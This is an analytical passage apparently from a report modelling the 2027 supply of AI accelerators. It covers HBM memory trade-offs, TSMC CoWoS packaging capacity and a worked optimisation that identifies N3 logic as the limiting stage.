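Rubin carries no more HBM than the B300. Nvidia originally said that its successor, Rubin Ultra, would have up to a terabyte per GPU. 권 (2026) reported in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* that by August Nvidia was testing versions with only 192 and 256 gigabytes, partly because it feared a shortage of HBM4E. A month later, Wang (2026) described a move from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*. Nvidia had not settled the final design in August, so a forecast for late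 2027 should include both a low-memory and a high-memory version of the chip.

On its October investor call, SK Hynix said that customers who can't get enough HBM use shorter stacks to spread the same memory over more accelerators (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). For example, at 98% yield per layer, 1.2 million good DRAM dies make about 78,000 working 12-layer stacks or 128,000 working 8-layer stacks. If each accelerator needs eight stacks of either height, the 8-layer stacks are enough for 63% more accelerators. They also waste fewer dies, so total working memory rises by 8%.

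HBM4E dies can hold more memory, so a chip that uses 8-layer stacks instead of 12-layer ones need not lose a third of its capacity. With 32-gigabit dies instead of 24-gigabit ones, an 8-layer stack holds 32 gigabytes, compared with 36 for today's 12-layer stack. Eight such stacks hold 256 gigabytes, the same as one of the Rubin Ultra samples. A supply model should therefore keep the number of layers and the capacity of each die as separate inputs, so that a modeller can change the design without rebuilding the calculation.

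### Choosing between HBM and ordinary DRAM

An HBM wafer holds a third or a quarter as many bits as a conventional DRAM wafer, so a memory maker that wants the most revenue per wafer will choose HBM only if it sells for at least three or four times as much per gigabyte. Patel says phone memory used to cost $3 to $4 per gigabyte and cost about $12 by March 2026.

| Price of ordinary DRAM per GB | HBM price for equal revenue, trade ratio 3 | HBM price for equal revenue, trade ratio 4 |
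|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | $10.50 | $14 |
| $12 | $36 | $48 |

At the old DRAM price, HBM at $12 to $15 per gigabyte earned about as much per wafer as ordinary DRAM, or more. At the new price, it earns less than half as much. The table overstates the change for the industry as a whole, because many buyers of ordinary DRAM were still paying older contract prices. But it also leaves out the extra cost of stacking and testing HBM, which would make HBM less profitable relative to ordinary DRAM.

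Chiam and colleagues reach a similar but milder conclusion. They found that profit margins on ordinary DRAM had approached or exceeded those on contracted HBM, which removed memory makers' usual reason to move more wafers to HBM. Contracts protected the HBM that customers had already ordered for 2026, so high DRAM prices mainly discouraged HBM production beyond those orders.

The 2027 contracts restore some of the incentive to make HBM. SK Hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said in October that the company had agreed volumes and prices with its main customers and expected the difference in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM to shrink significantly (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). Micron expects the same after a sharp rise in HBM prices (박, 2026, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*). But both companies expect the gap only to narrow. Ordinary DRAM may well remain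 more profitable in 2027, so a model should not assume that memory makers will use every spare wafer for HBM.

### How much memory fewer phones and PCs would free

Chiam and colleagues calculate how much DRAM would become available if sales of consumer devices fell. A 25% fall would free 27,690 million gigabits, which they compare with nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand. This makes the gain look enormous, but those are bits of ordinary DRAM. To find out how much HBM the same wafers could make, a modeller has to divide by the trade ratio:

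1. 27,690 million gigabits ÷ 8 = 3.46 billion gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.
2. At a trade ratio of four, the same wafers make 0.87 billion gigabytes of HBM.
3. This is about 20% of 2026 HBM demand instead of 80%.
4. At 288 gigabytes each, it is enough for 3 million Rubins, before packaging losses. Without the trade ratio, the answer would have been 12 million.

| Fall in device sales | Ordinary DRAM freed | HBM at ratio 3 | HBM at ratio 4 | Rubins at ratio 4 |
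|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.38 billion GB | 0.46 billion GB | 0.35 billion GB | 1.2 million |
| 25% | 3.46 billion GB | 1.15 billion GB | 0.87 billion GB | 3.0 million |
| 50% | 6.92 billion GB | 2.31 billion GB | 1.73 billion GB | 6.0 million |

Even these figures are probably too high. In the three cases, the freed bits rise in proportion to the fall in sales, which implies that each unsold device would have held an average amount of memory. Patel expects most of the fall to come from cheap phones, which hold less than average. Server memory will also compete for the freed wafers. Chiam and colleagues expect growth in server memory demand to more than offset weaker demand from phones and PCs over two years.

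Chiam and colleagues consider a fall of 10–15% most likely and think that memory makers have already planned for it. A modeller who starts from the suppliers' HBM plans should therefore add no supply for a fall of that size. Only the part beyond about 15% is new supply, and memory makers need enough stacking equipment to use it.

### What the suppliers plan for 2027

SK Hynix expects HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in volume and revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Micron began shipping HBM4 for Rubin in March and says it is increasing output about twice as fast as it did with 12-layer HBM3E. Nvidia certified all three suppliers in June, although Chiam and colleagues thought in early 2026 that Micron was behind on HBM4's speed requirements.

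TechSoda argues that Nvidia's certification now matters more than factory capacity. This is a convincing explanation of which company gets the orders, since early estimates gave SK Hynix 60–70% of Rubin's HBM4 and Samsung 20–30%. It is less convincing as a limit on total supply now that Nvidia has certified all three suppliers. A model can exclude a supplier's stacks from Nvidia's supply until Nvidia certifies them, then count them fully.

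The main additions with published dates are:

| Supplier | Addition | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X fab in Cheongju | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix | More HBM4 packaging and test equipment | In full use in the first half of 2027 |
| SK Hynix | First fab in Yongin | Output begins to rise in 2027 |
| Micron | Up to 60,000 more HBM wafers a month | By the end of 2026 |
| Micron | HBM assembly and test plant in Singapore | Adds supply from 2027 |

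*AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (권, 2026) gives the date for SK Hynix's HBM4 equipment, and Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gives the date for the Singapore plant. Both companies are investing in stacking and testing as well as wafers. With M15X full and Yongin only starting, SK Hynix's HBM growth in early 2027 has to come largely from better yields, newer DRAM processes and wafers moved from ordinary DRAM.

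Chen (2026), in *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%*, reports that Samsung's next-generation memory achieved "reliability yields" above 70% in internal tests. That figure is probably the share of samples that survive stress testing, so it should not be used as a production yield in a model.

SK Hynix's new buildings, like TSMC's, will add capacity gradually. The company is speeding up construction in Yongin and at another Cheongju site, but plans to open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires, according to 권 and 박.

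The suppliers agree that memory will stay scarce. SK Hynix says customers want more than twice what it can supply, and that its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029. Signed long-term contracts cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, so its claim to be sold out also depends on negotiations. Micron expects supply to become tighter in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Both companies benefit when customers expect a shortage, but their high prices and the changes to Rubin Ultra suggest the shortage is real.

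From these statements, a modeller can reasonably assume that customers will buy all the HBM the suppliers make, but still has to estimate how much that will be. SK Hynix plans to double its memory production capacity over five years, or about 15% growth a year. For HBM output to grow faster, the company will have to give HBM a larger share of its wafers or get more working bits from each wafer.

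## Estimating advanced packaging capacity

More logic dies and HBM lead to more AI chips only if there is enough capacity to package them. The available figures for CoWoS capacity come from analysts and equipment suppliers. These figures are measured in interposer wafers, and the number of packages that fit on a wafer varies widely between designs.

### What a failed package destroys

The cost of a fault in CoWoS depends on when it occurs:

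1. TSMC tests the logic dies, and the memory makers test the HBM stacks. A part that fails here is the only thing lost.
2. TSMC makes a wafer of interposers. If it finds bad wiring at this point, it can avoid putting good dies on that interposer.
3. TSMC solders the dies and stacks to the interposers. A warped or misplaced part can leave a connection open.
4. Resin hardens around the parts, which makes it impractical to remove a faulty one without damaging the others.
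5. TSMC grinds the wafer thinner and cuts it into packages, which can crack the silicon.
6. TSMC or a partner solders each package to a substrate. The silicon, resin and substrate expand by different amounts when heated, so the package can warp and break its joints.

From the fourth step on, one bad joint in a B300 usually means scrapping two working logic dies and eight working HBM stacks. At $15 per gigabyte, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, the memory is worth about $4,300. The two dies cost about $830 if a $17,500 wafer yields 42 working dies, and the packaging costs about $1,060 if a $17,000 wafer holds 16 packages. On these figures, the scrapped dies and memory are worth nearly five times as much as the packaging.

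The physical losses matter more when memory is scarce. To finish a million B300s at a 95% packaging yield, TSMC has to start about 1,053,000, and it scraps 421,000 HBM stacks in the process. At a 98% yield, it scraps 163,000. The stacks saved are enough to start another 32,000 chips.

### CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L

Two versions of the process matter for AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* gives them different yields and prices:

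| | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L |
|---|---|---|
| Interposer | One sheet of silicon | Moulded material with small silicon bridges |
| Used for | Nvidia's H100 and H200, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, AMD's accelerators | Nvidia's Blackwell chips |
| Packaging yield | 95–99% | Lower, but rising through 2025 |
| Price per wafer | $12,000 | $17,000 |

CoWoS-L had poor yields at first. A change to one of the masks fixed the problem by late 2024, but Epoch AI still assumes a lower yield for CoWoS-L than for CoWoS-S because CoWoS-L is newer and more complex.

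That gap may now have closed. In August 2026 Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said that yields on the company's 5.5-reticle packages were consistently above 98% and as high as 99% for some products, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). A reticle is 858 mm², the size limit for a single die, so these packages are very large and almost certainly CoWoS-L. TSMC may not count every failure in the final tests, so 95–99% is a sensible range for both types in 2026. Moving across that range changes output by only about 4%, far less than the uncertainty in capacity.

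CoWoS-S capacity can't always be used for CoWoS-L, or vice versa. Epoch AI cites industry reports that CoWoS-S inventory built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L supply remained tight for Blackwell. A model that combines the two types could show spare capacity that Nvidia could not use. Public capacity figures rarely separate them, so a modeller who wants to do so has to estimate each type's share from the chips in production.

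Prices matter less here than for logic and memory, because modellers estimate packaging capacity directly in wafers instead of dividing revenue by a price. Prices do still affect cost estimates. TSMC has reportedly considered charging 20% more for CoWoS (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). That would add about $210 to the cost of a B300, or roughly 3% of the cost of its memory, logic and packaging, so it would hardly reduce demand.

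### From year-end reports to quarterly capacity

Epoch AI uses a capacity of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers per month (wpm) for the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 for 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025. It assumes capacity rises in a straight line between these dates, then adds up the monthly figures in each quarter.

The first quarter of 2025 works like this, using the midpoint of each range:

1. Capacity rose from 37,500 wpm at the end of 2024 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, an increase of about 2,708 each month.
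2. By the middle of January, half a month into the year, it was about 38,850. It was 41,560 in mid-February and 44,270 in mid-March.
3. The three months add up to about 124,700 wafers.

The low ends of both ranges give 116,000 wafers, and the high ends give 133,000. The same method gives about 149,000 for the second quarter, 173,000 for the third and 198,000 for the fourth.

If a modeller instead took the year-end rate of 70,000 as the average for 2025, the first quarter would come to 210,000 wafers, which is 68% too high. The error is smaller over a whole year but still serious:

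| Year | Year-end capacity (wpm) | Wafers in the year, interpolated | Year-end rate × 12 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 37,500 | 312,000 | 450,000 | 44% |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 645,000 | 840,000 | 30% |
| 2026, Epoch AI's range | 100,000 | 1,020,000 | 1,200,000 | 18% |
| 2026, later reports | 130,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,560,000 | 30% |
| 2027, if 200,000 is right | 200,000 | 1,980,000 | 2,400,000 | 21% |

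Epoch AI's published results allow a check on the interpolation. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 wafers in 2025, or 58.5% of the total, which implies a total of 644,000, almost exactly the figure in the table. The same calculation for 2024 gives 350,000, 12% above the table, so a straight line between the midpoints does not fully reproduce Epoch AI's series for that year.

The straight line is a guess, because TSMC adds capacity in steps, as each building or batch of equipment becomes ready. If all of the 2025 increase had come in the second half of the year, the annual total would have been about 548,000 wafers instead of 645,000. A reliable mid-year figure would improve the estimate. The totals also measure capacity rather than output, and new lines rarely run at full capacity from the first day.

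### How the estimates for 2026 and 2027 rose

Forecasts of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026 have risen sharply. In June 2025, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research company, expected 88,000 wpm and thought a shortage in 2026 was unlikely. Epoch AI later used 90,000 to 110,000. By June 2026, investors expected 120,000 to 140,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). A month later, equipment makers said TSMC would exceed 130,000, up from its original plan of 110,000, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026).

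A model should now use the later range. Epoch AI's figure may have been a reasonable estimate of TSMC's plan before the company raised it. Replacing 100,000 with 130,000 adds 180,000 wafers, or 18%, to the 2026 total and raises the starting point for 2027.

The equipment makers gave a target of about 200,000 wafers per month for the end of 2027 and called it conservative. Optimists expected 240,000 to 260,000. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributes the 200,000 figure to "market chatter". Her article and the Chinese one both come from DIGITIMES, so they count as one source. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which draws on a different Taiwanese outlet, gives 260,000 for 2028, a year later than the optimists do.

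TSMC's statements fit the lower figure of 200,000 wpm better. In May 2026 the company forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about nineteenfold. Reaching 200,000 wpm at 80% a year implies a capacity of about 10,600 wpm in 2022, which is plausible given 13,000 to 16,000 wpm in 2023. Reaching 260,000 wpm from the same base would take growth of 90% a year, which TSMC probably wouldn't have described as "more than 80%". But the company did not publish its 2022 capacity, so this is only a weak check.

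The interpolated capacity can also be checked against projected annual totals. Investors projected about 1.3 million wafers for TSMC in 2026 and as many as 2 million in 2027, according to TrendForce. The interpolated totals are 1.2 million and 1.98 million. The small gap in 2026 could mean that TSMC added capacity early in the year.

These numbers are easy to confuse because the same figure can refer to different things. DIGITIMES also forecast 1.313 million wafers for 2026, but that figure covers the whole world and includes processes similar to CoWoS. The June report's total of nearly 200,000 wpm in 2026 combines TSMC with outside packaging companies, whereas the 200,000 for 2027 is for TSMC alone.

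Late equipment deliveries may delay the 2027 expansion. In July 2026, TSMC had not yet divided its orders among equipment makers, who need at least seven to nine months to deliver. A machine ordered that August would arrive between March and May 2027 and would then need to be installed and tested. Much of the new capacity would therefore come in the second half of 2027, so assuming that capacity grows linearly would overestimate output for the year.

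The forecast of 88,000 wpm was made 18 months ahead and now looks about a third too low. A similar error in either direction in the 2027 figure would put capacity between about 135,000 and 300,000 wpm. The bottom of that range would mean almost no growth in 2027 and the top would exceed the optimists' estimate, so 160,000 to 260,000 wpm is a more reasonable range.

### From wafers to packages

The number of finished packages depends on how many interposers fit on each wafer:

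**Packages = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield**

Epoch AI estimates packages per wafer by drawing each chip's layout, allowing 11 by 11 mm for each HBM stack, and counting how many copies fit on a 300 mm wafer. The same method works for two simplified designs, both with 26 by 33 mm logic dies and a 1 mm border around the whole layout.

A small package, like the H200's, has one logic die with three HBM stacks on each side. It measures about 50 by 35 mm, an area of two reticles, and 28 fit on a wafer. A large package, like the B300's, has two logic dies joined along their long edges, with four HBM stacks on each side. It measures about 57 by 54 mm, an area of 3.6 reticles, and 16 fit on a wafer.

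| Package | Interposer area | Packages per wafer | Packages a month from 100,000 wafers, before losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the H200 | 2.0 reticles | 28 | 2.8 million |
| Like the B300 | 3.6 reticles | 16 | 1.6 million |
| Square, 5.5 reticles | 5.5 reticles | 9 | 0.9 million |
| Planned for 2028 | 14 reticles | 2 or 3 | 0.2–0.3 million |

The 124,700 wafers of early 2025 could have supplied about 1.9 million packages the size of the B300 at a 95% yield, or 3.4 million the size of the H200 at a 97% yield.

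The counts are sensitive to small changes in the layout, because the outermost packages only just fit. A border of 2 mm instead of 1 mm would reduce the number of large packages per wafer from 16 to 12, and the number of small ones from 28 to 24. Unless a modeller knows the real dimensions, a range, such as 12 to 16 for the large package, is better than a single number.

Because packages are getting bigger, wafer capacity grows faster than the number of packages produced. Suppose capacity rises 86%, from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers per month, while every package grows from the B300's size to 5.5 reticles. TSMC could then make 1.17 million packages a month, only 4% more than the 1.12 million it could make before.

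This exaggerates the problem for computing power, since a bigger package holds more silicon. The total area of the packages would rise by about 60%, which is less than 86% because large rectangles waste more of a round wafer. A forecast of chip counts therefore needs a package size for each generation, and a comparison between generations should use computing power as well as chip counts.

TSMC expects to make a still larger package in 2028, a 14-reticle design with about ten large logic dies and 20 HBM stacks. Only two or three of these would fit on a wafer, wasting roughly half its area or more. This is one reason TSMC is developing CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate), which uses rectangular panels. TrendForce reports that pilot production is due in mid-2027 and full production in 2028 or 2029, with Nvidia's Feynman chips expected to be the first to use it. From then on, modellers will have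 to count panels separately from wafers, because the two hold different numbers of packages.

Some CoWoS wafers also go to products other than accelerators. Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that AI agents have increased demand for ordinary processors, and that Morgan Stanley expects this to raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share. Chen and Chen report in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* that Nvidia had booked more than half of the capacity for those two years by late 2025. A model that assigned all of AMD's wafers to accelerators would overestimate how many accelerators AMD can make.

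### Was packaging still short in 2026?

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as "tight but easing" and said logic and memory wafers were the main bottleneck. But in July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Wang (2026) described the constraint in even stronger terms in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*.

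These statements are less contradictory than they sound, because supply can be catching up with demand and still fall short of it. In June, investors estimated that the shortfall in CoWoS supply would shrink from about 20% to about 10% by the end of the year. Demand also changed between March and July. TSMC raised its 2026 budget, and Wei said the main reason was that demand kept increasing.

The speakers also had different reasons for their statements. Wei was answering a question about competition from Intel's packaging, and a shortage let him present a rival as helpful. His answer is still useful evidence because he said more packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell more logic wafers. That would make sense only if some customers had, or could get, more dies than TSMC could package. Nearly four weeks later Jun He, who runs packaging, was more positive: "We haven't fully met demand yet,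 but we're getting very close." He named memory and substrates as the next bottlenecks. In September, Chen still found CoWoS in short supply.

Packaging was probably short for most of 2026, but less so towards the end. Even so, it may not have limited the total number of AI chips. If customers want 30% more logic wafers and 10% more packaging than TSMC has, both are short, but extra packaging alone would add few chips. Wei's comment suggests that some customers needed packaging most, while Chiam and colleagues were describing the whole industry.

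Forecasts for the next few years differ too. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), a release reprinted by I-Connect007, describes a shortage that has spread to packaging equipment, substrates and materials. In it, TrendForce expects the severe shortage to ease slightly by 2027. AsiaAI.FYI advises chip designers to plan for a bottleneck until at least 2028, but offers less evidence for its date than TrendForce does.

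### Why packaging capacity follows logic

Chiam and colleagues reported that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the logic wafers it expects to have. It can do so because packaging capacity expands faster than logic capacity. CoWoS does not need EUV tools and its equipment arrives within a year, whereas a new logic fab takes two to three years.

The amount of packaging that a given supply of logic needs is:

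**CoWoS wafers needed = logic wafers × working dies per wafer ÷ (dies per package × packages per CoWoS wafer)**

Suppose TSMC expects to make 100,000 logic wafers per month for chips like the B300, each with 42 working dies. Those 4.2 million dies would go into 2.1 million packages, and at 16 packages per CoWoS wafer, TSMC would need about 131,000 CoWoS wafers per month. If yield improved to 54 working dies per logic wafer, it would need about 169,000. Better logic yields can therefore cause a packaging shortage even if TSMC doesn't increase its logic wafer production.

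Wei said TSMC moves money between logic and packaging depending on where the bottleneck is. The company sets aside 10–20% of its budget for packaging, testing, mask-making and other items, which is $6 billion to $13 billion in 2026. Testing equipment has also been scarce, so part of this money goes to testers, and that total is a poor guide to how many CoWoS lines TSMC will add.

A model should therefore treat packaging capacity as nearly fixed for the next two or three quarters, because TSMC has already ordered the equipment. Beyond about a year, capacity should rise with the expected supply of logic, but no faster than TSMC can build. According to Jun He, TSMC has nearly doubled CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years, so a doubling each year is a reasonable upper limit.

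If a model's packaging capacity closely matches its logic supply in 2028, the match may simply reflect TSMC's planning and does not confirm either estimate. A reported packaging target is more informative as a clue to how much logic and memory TSMC expects. For example, if TSMC cut its 2027 target, the cause could be a delay at an N3 fab rather than a packaging problem.

### Packaging outside TSMC

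One of the two main alternatives for customers who can't get enough CoWoS is an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT), a contractor that packages chips for other firms. The largest are ASE, which owns SPIL, and Amkor. Nvidia used Amkor to package H200s for China, according to Chiam and colleagues. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) attributes much of ASE's growth to TSMC's CoWoS shortage and a gradual rise in outsourcing. UMC, another Taiwanese contract chipmaker, is also expanding.

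The investors cited in June 2026 expected OSATs to add 50,000 to 60,000 wpm, but DIGITIMES' older forecast implies an average of about 30,000 wpm for all companies other than TSMC. Subtracting TSMC's roughly 948,000 wafers from the forecast's global total for 2026 leaves 365,000 for the year. Both estimates could be right if OSAT capacity grew quickly during the year, but neither shows how much of that capacity suits the largest AI chips.

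Outsourced capacity is also easy to count twice. A contractor adds to the supply of interposer wafers if it carries out the whole process, but not if it only attaches packages to substrates after TSMC has assembled them on interposers. When it is unclear which kind of work an OSAT figure covers, a modeller can count half of the figure and test how much the result changes with none or all of it.

The other alternative is Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB), which connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges set into the substrate, so the package needs no large interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges. Chiam and colleagues say that Trainium and Google's TPUs are adopting EMIB to different degrees, and TrendForce's *TSMC Welcomes Intel's EMIB for More Market Flexibility* (2026) reports growing interest from large AI customers.

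Intel says it can already make packages larger than six reticles with EMIB-T and expects to pass 12 in 2028. TSMC's current packages are slightly smaller, at 5.5 reticles, but it plans larger ones than Intel for 2028, at 14. Package size alone does not show that Intel can produce in volume. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) says that CoWoS's high scrap costs and limited capacity give Intel an opportunity, but that success depends on Intel delivering on time, winning large partners and solving problems with heat and integration. According to 张, Wei said in October that he believed no other company was mass-producing five-reticle packages. That conflicts with Intel's account unless Intel's largest packages are not yet in volume production.

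Counts of CoWoS wafers exclude EMIB capacity, so a model needs a separate row for it, measured in packages. No public figure supports a precise estimate, and a cautious forecast would add only a small amount before 2028. Chips packaged with EMIB would still need the same logic dies and HBM. They would also need large substrates, which Jun He expects to be scarce for the next few years, so EMIB could ease the interposer shortage but still be limited by the supply of substrates.

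## Combining the stages to find the limiting one

The supply estimates so far are in EUV passes, wafers, gigabytes and packages. To compare them, a modeller converts each into the number of AI chips it could support, measured here in gigawatts of chips like Nvidia's Rubin. The lowest figure is the estimated output of AI chips. EUV tools complicate this because TSMC and the memory makers both need them, and both also use them to make chips for phones and PCs.

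### The model as an optimisation

An optimisation finds the largest value of one quantity that stays within a set of limits. Here the quantity is G, the gigawatts of AI chips that a year's supply of components could make:

**Maximise G, subject to:**

- **EUV:** (logic passes + DRAM passes per gigawatt) × G + passes for other products ≤ all EUV passes
- **N3:** N3 wafers per gigawatt × G ≤ N3 wafers available to AI
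- **HBM:** HBM per gigawatt × G ≤ HBM available
- **Packaging:** CoWoS wafers per gigawatt × G ≤ CoWoS wafers available

A spreadsheet can solve this. The number of EUV passes for other products has to be fixed, because a model that only maximises AI chips would otherwise allocate none to phones.

The EUV limit also needs care, because a tool in a TSMC fab cannot expose SK Hynix's wafers. Patel's 2 million passes per gigawatt divide into about 1.19 million for logic and 0.81 million for DRAM. Suppose that ASML has ten new tools to sell, that logic and DRAM are both short of EUV, and that nothing else is scarce. At 75 wafers an hour, the number of extra chips depends on who gets the tools:

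| Tools for logic | Tools for DRAM | Extra logic, GW | Extra DRAM, GW | Extra AI chips, GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

The optimal split is six and four. ASML's customers decide separately how many tools to order, so the actual split may differ. The single EUV limit above therefore gives the most the tools could support, and a more careful model would have separate EUV limits for logic and DRAM.

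### Shadow prices

The shadow price of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else unchanged. If ASML has divided the ten tools equally, the shadow price of a tool for logic is about 0.5 GW. One more tool for DRAM adds nothing, because the memory makers already have more EUV capacity than the available logic can use. Any stage with spare capacity has a shadow price of zero for the same reason.

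A shadow price holds only for small changes. Adding two or three more logic tools makes DRAM the limit, and the shadow price of a logic tool then falls to zero.

Two stages can also tie as the limiting one. If logic and packaging can each support 40 GW, expanding either one alone doesn't raise the total, but expanding both would. Ties are likely because TSMC plans its packaging around its logic. A stage with a shadow price of zero may therefore have no spare capacity, so a modeller should also test increases in two stages at once.

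### A worked example for 2027

The example estimates how many gigawatts of Rubin-class chips manufacturers could build from the components produced in 2027. A gigawatt corresponds to about 350,000 Rubins, each with 288 gigabytes of HBM. Patel's gigawatts count only the power the servers draw, and he adds 20–30% for losses and cooling to get the total power.

**Logic.** TSMC's N3 output should rise from 180,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026 to 210,000 by mid-2027, according to *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026). TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) also gives 180,000, but a few months sooner. Both rely on newspapers from the same Taiwanese publishing group, so they are close to a single source. If output then stays at 210,000 per month, TSMC would make 2.43 million N3 wafers in 2027. Of these, 2.09 million would go to AI if its share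 is 86%, as Chiam and colleagues forecast.

The reported wafer counts are hard to reconcile with TSMC's revenue. TrendForce puts N3 wafer starts at nearly 150,000 a month in the first half of 2026, which suggests about 450,000 finished wafers in the third quarter. N3 revenue was about $13.1 billion that quarter, or $29,000 per wafer, well above Epoch AI's price range. Either prices have risen a lot or the reported starts are too low.

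The evidence is weakest for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because no supplier has published its planned volume for 2027. The example assumes a 2027 supply of 5.6 billion gigabytes, which is 30% more than the 4.3 billion gigabytes of 2026 demand that Chiam and colleagues' figures imply.

**Packaging.** If CoWoS capacity rises from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers per month over the year, it provides 1.98 million wafers. SemiMedia cites a TrendForce forecast of more than 60% growth by 2027, which would raise capacity from 130,000 to at least 208,000 wafers per month. The example assumes 12 Rubins per CoWoS wafer and a 98% yield, in line with *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026).

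Some HBM and CoWoS will go to accelerators that do not use N3 for their main dies, such as Blackwell, and some CoWoS will go to ordinary processors. The example sets aside 20% of the HBM and 20% of the CoWoS for these uses.

**EUV.** The tools installed by early 2026, at the midpoint of Patel's range, provide 275 tool-years in 2027. Deliveries in 2026 and 2027 add about 68 more, after six months to install each tool. At 75 wafers an hour for the older tools and 107 for the newer ones, the total is 220 million passes. Other products use a large share of them:

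| Other product | Wafers, millions | Passes per wafer | Passes, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 for phones and PCs | 0.34 | 20 | 7 |
| N2 | 1.26 | 25 (assumed) | 32 |
| N5 family | 2.0 (assumed) | 15 (assumed) | 30 |
| DRAM outside AI | 14 (rough estimate) | 4 (assumed) | 56 |
| Samsung and Intel logic | – | – | 10 (assumed) |
| Total | | | 135 |

The N2 wafers come from 정's capacity figures. TrendForce's *TSMC After Earnings Call* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects N5 capacity to shrink from 2027, so N5 output is below its late-2025 rate of 2.3 million wafers a year. Non-AI DRAM gets fewer passes per wafer than AI DRAM because more of it uses older processes.

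These are all the inputs:

| Input for 2027 | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| N3 output | 2.43 million wafers | Press reports to mid-2027, then assumed flat |
| AI's share of N3 | 86% | Forecast by Chiam and colleagues |
| N3 wafers per GW | 55,000 | Patel |
| HBM output | 5.6 billion GB | Assumed growth of 30% |
| Rubins per GW | 350,000 | Derived from SemiAnalysis's figures |
| CoWoS output | 1.98 million wafers | Reported target, assumed steady growth |
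| Rubins per CoWoS wafer | 12 | Assumed |
| Packaging yield | 98% | Press report |
| HBM and CoWoS for other chips | 20% of each | Assumed |
| EUV passes per GW | 2.0 million | Patel |
| All EUV passes | 220 million | Derived from assumed tool speeds and installation time |
| EUV passes for other products | 135 million | Mostly assumed |

Dividing each component's supply by the amount needed per gigawatt gives four upper limits on capacity, in gigawatts. The decimals are there only so that readers can check the arithmetic.

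| Stage | Available | Needed per GW | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 logic | 2.09 million wafers | 55,000 | 38.0 GW |
| EUV | 85 million passes | 2.0 million | 42.5 GW |
| HBM | 4.47 billion GB | 103 million | 43.5 GW |
| Packaging | 1.58 million wafers | 29,800 | 53.2 GW |

Logic is the limiting stage, and it caps output at 38 GW, or about 13 million Rubins. Another 1,000 N3 wafers would add 0.018 GW, or about 6,400 Rubins (the shadow price), while a little more capacity at any of the other three stages would add nothing. At Patel's cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, each N3 wafer supports about $900,000 of data centre investment, but the wafer itself costs perhaps $20,000 to $30,000. This helps explain why AI companies can outbid phone makers.

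The source of extra wafers affects how many AI can use before another stage becomes the limit. If TSMC makes them in a new fab, EUV becomes the limit after about 250,000 wafers. If TSMC diverts them from phones, the EUV passes used for those wafers also become available to AI, which can then use about 300,000 wafers before HBM becomes the limit.

The EUV ceiling is the least reliable of the four because it is a small difference between two large numbers. A 10% error in total passes would move it by 11 GW. Published wafer capacities are already based on the assumption that TSMC will have enough tools, so for such a near-term year, the EUV ceiling is mainly a check on whether the planned capacity is feasible.

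### What would change the answer

The next step is to change one input at a time until a different stage becomes the limit:

| Input | Base value | Value at which the limit changes | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of N3 | 86% | Above 98% | HBM |
| N3 wafers per GW | 55,000 | Below 48,000 | HBM |
| HBM growth in 2027 | 30% | Below 14% | HBM |
| Speed of newer EUV tools | 107 wafers an hour | Below 90 | EUV |
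| Rubins per CoWoS wafer | 12 | Below 8.6 | Packaging |

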